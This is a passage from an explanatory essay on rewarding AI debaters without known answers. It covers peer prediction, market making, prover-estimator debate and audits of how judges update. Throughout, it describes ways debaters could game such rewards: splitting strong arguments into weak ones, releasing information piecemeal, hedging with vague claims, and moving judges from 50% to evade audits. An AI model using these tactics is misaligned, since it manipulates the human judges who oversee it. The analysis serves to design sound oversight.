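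A debater could also manipulate the score if developers treated the surprisingly common answer as the correct one. It might tell the judges, "Most people will never admit it, but eating meat is wrong." Judges persuaded by the rest of its case would answer "yes" but predict that few others would, so "yes" would be more common than the judges predicted.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related method, peer prediction, to train and evaluate models without correct answers. The basic proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that all participants have the same prior beliefs, and the paper calls this assumption the method's biggest practical barrier. The paper also proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differences in priors. Contested propositions would be a hard test of that result, because people's priors on them differ widely, often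 along political lines.

### Predicting where the judge will settle

In *AI safety via market making*, Evan Hubinger proposed training one model, the predictor, to estimate the credence the judge will end with. A second model, the adversary, then presents an argument, and its reward depends on how far the judge's final credence is from that estimate, in either direction. The predictor revises its estimate after seeing the argument, and the process repeats until the estimate stops changing. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

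Suppose the predictor starts at 0.5 and the adversary moves the judge to 0.95 with an exaggerated argument. Once the predictor predicts 0.95, the adversary can earn more reward by exposing the exaggeration, which brings the judge down to 0.7. If no further argument moves the judge from 0.7, the predictor should learn to predict 0.7 from the start. Arguments that persuade the judge only until someone rebuts them would then not affect the final estimate.

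This improves on a belief-shift reward because the adversary earns nothing for moving the judge to an opinion the predictor already expected. But the method finds the judge's stable opinion, which may be wrong. Hubinger acknowledges that it could settle on a view the judge holds because false arguments are more convincing than true ones.

The judge may also never settle, because on a contested moral proposition there might always be another argument that moves the judge a few points. The predictor would then keep changing its estimates, or settle only because the adversary had run out of time.

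The adversary must also maximize only the reward for its next argument. If it plans ahead, it can earn more by releasing its information in small pieces and collecting a reward for each. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts market making to groups of language models that buy and sell claims according to their beliefs. The resulting price reflects the models' beliefs, which may differ from what a human judge would end up believing.

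### Probabilities for smaller claims

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator also has to give a probability for each of the prover's smaller claims. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed the rewards so that the prover bets on whether a probability is too high or too low, and the estimator loses nothing if its probabilities are right.

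Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and the prover bets that this is too low. If the human judges the claim true in the final check, the prover gains 0.3 points; if false, the prover loses 0.7. If 70% of such claims are true, the bet gains nothing on average. If 90% are true, it gains 0.2. In earlier rounds, the bet is scored by comparing the estimator's old probability with the one implied by its new probabilities for the smaller claims, so the estimator also loses points for being inconsistent.

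This rewards stated uncertainty without requiring a known answer to the whole question. It still needs human judgement on the last small claim, and the proofs assume that judgement is correct. A debate on a wealth tax might end with a question about one country's tax receipts, which people can check, or with the claim that people are entitled to whatever they earn, which is at least as contested as the original proposition.

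The guarantee also depends on the argument being stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Even if a sixth of all the studies turned out to be flawed, most would still support it. They measure the stability of an argument with a number, ρ, which is 4 in this example and higher for more fragile arguments. With d levels of smaller claims, an honest prover can count on an average payment of at least:

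guaranteed payment = 1 ÷ ρ^(d + 1)

With ρ at 4 and three levels, this advantage is 1/256, or about 0.004, while a single bet in the last round can win or lose up to 1. Even occasional mistakes by the human judge could hide an advantage that small. The work is also theoretical, so it doesn't show how well language models would learn to estimate these probabilities.

### Auditing how judges change their minds

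Without a substitute for the outcome, developers could still check whether judges respond to evidence as rational people would. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, base such a check on two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence. Uncertainty is m(1 − m), where m is the credence, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule:

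expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

If a turn takes the judge from m to m′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2m − 1) × (m − m′). The first factor is fixed before the turn, and the second averages zero for an ideal judge, so the product averages zero too.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone watching two coin tosses and estimating the chance of two heads, which starts at 25%. Heads followed by tails takes the estimate to 50% and then to 0%, a movement of 5/16. Across all four possible results, movement averages 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

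Suppose a judge reports a credence after every turn of a debate and goes from 30% to 60%, 35%, 65% and finally 40%. The movement is about 0.31, but uncertainty has risen by 0.03. One such judge proves little, because evidence sometimes conflicts. If judges behave like this on average over hundreds of debates, they are probably reacting too strongly to whoever spoke last. Developers can detect this without knowing which propositions are true.

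People often fail the test even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than three thousand people forecasting world events and found that their beliefs moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found that survey respondents' beliefs about their future wages moved more than five times as much as their uncertainty fell. Developers would therefore need a baseline, for example from judges who read neutral summaries of the same evidence.

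Opposite errors can also cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found that people move their beliefs too much in response to weak evidence and too little in response to strong evidence. A debater could exploit this by breaking a strong argument into several weak ones, and an average over all the turns might hide this tactic.

The audit has a more serious gap at 50%, where 2m − 1 is zero. A debater that moves every judge from 50% to 75% in one turn, whichever side it argues, passes the audit perfectly. Developers may prefer judges who start near 50%, so this could be common. They would have to check separately whether judges moved towards a trained debater when it argued each side of the same propositions.

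Careless reporting also inflates measured movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, notes that random errors with variance σ² add 2σ² to the movement at each step. If judges' reports have random errors of 5 percentage points, six turns add about 0.03, nearly as much as the 0.04 from a real move from 50% to 70%. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their test when total movement is below 3, and it would take about 75 debates with a single move of that size to reach 3.

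The audit also requires people to report their beliefs as probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that when people estimate a quantity whose possible range is unknown, no pattern of changes in their estimates is suspicious by itself. Agreement ratings on moral statements have a similar problem, because a rating of 70 may not represent a probability.

For model judges, *Martingale Score* (2025) offers a simpler test, which checks whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which that belief will change. If it does, the model is not responding only to new evidence. Developers should keep all of these tests out of the reward. If debaters lost points whenever judges failed a test, they could learn to exploit judges in ways the test does not detect, such as moving a judge's belief far from 50% in a single step.

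### Hedging and lost conviction

If a reward measures only calibration, debaters can satisfy it by never committing to anything. When half of a set of propositions are true, a debater that leaves every judge at 50% on each one produces perfect calibration, but the judges learn nothing. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) does not rank methods by calibration error.

A proper scoring rule avoids this problem when the outcomes are known. If the evidence warrants 90% confidence in half of the propositions and 10% in the rest, leaving every judge at 50% gives an average Brier score of 0.25. Leaving judges at 90% and 10% respectively gives 0.09. Lower is better, so the debater scores better by distinguishing the two groups.

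Vague doubt can still earn part of the reward when judges are overconfident. If a judge starts at 95% and the evidence warrants 70%, moving the judge to 70% earns 0.06 on average, and moving them to 50% earns 0.02. A debater that cannot work out what the evidence warrants could say "experts disagree" in every debate and earn the smaller reward. If the target comes from a divided panel, 50% may even be the best answer.

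Debaters could also hedge by making claims too vague to be wrong. Band and colleagues noticed that their models wrote a higher proportion of less precise claims, which counted as accurate because they were still correct. A debater might replace "The tax raised half as much as the government predicted" with "The tax had some disappointing results". Judges would be less likely to believe something false, but they would also have less information.

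Conversely, debaters might talk judges out of convictions they are right to hold. If a debater lowers a judge from 99% to 90% when the evidence warrants 99%, the judge's expected Brier loss rises by only 0.008. That is a fifth of the increase from leaving a judge at 50% when the evidence warrants 70%. The logarithmic score penalizes the two mistakes about equally, so it protects strong convictions better. But it gives an infinite loss when a judge puts a true proposition at 0%, and people do sometimes answer 0%. Developers could prevent this by limiting judges' answers to a range such as 1% to 99%.

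### What calibration means for moral claims

Calibration applies to moral claims such as "Eating meat is wrong" only if there are moral truths, and even then nobody can check it by counting how many of the claims turn out true. Scoring judges against what most people will think in fifty years would measure how well they predict opinion. A judge in 1800 who correctly believed that slavery was wrong could have scored badly if most people still accepted it in 1850.

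Developers could still use the Brier score for the factual claims that a moral argument relies on. In a debate on eating meat, they could score judges on questions such as what share of hens live in cages, and give no reward for the final moral rating. Debaters would then have less reason to exploit the judge's feelings about the main question, but also less reason to find good moral arguments.

A judge's probabilities should also be consistent with each other, whether or not there are moral facts. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that fish feel pain, and is 80% confident that eating fish is wrong if they do and 30% confident if they don't. These answers imply a credence of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60%, that eating fish is wrong. If the judge reports 85% after a debate without changing the other answers, those answers don't explain the extra 25 points. The debater may have found a reason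 that the questions left out, so developers could ask the judge to name it before deciding whether to reward the shift.
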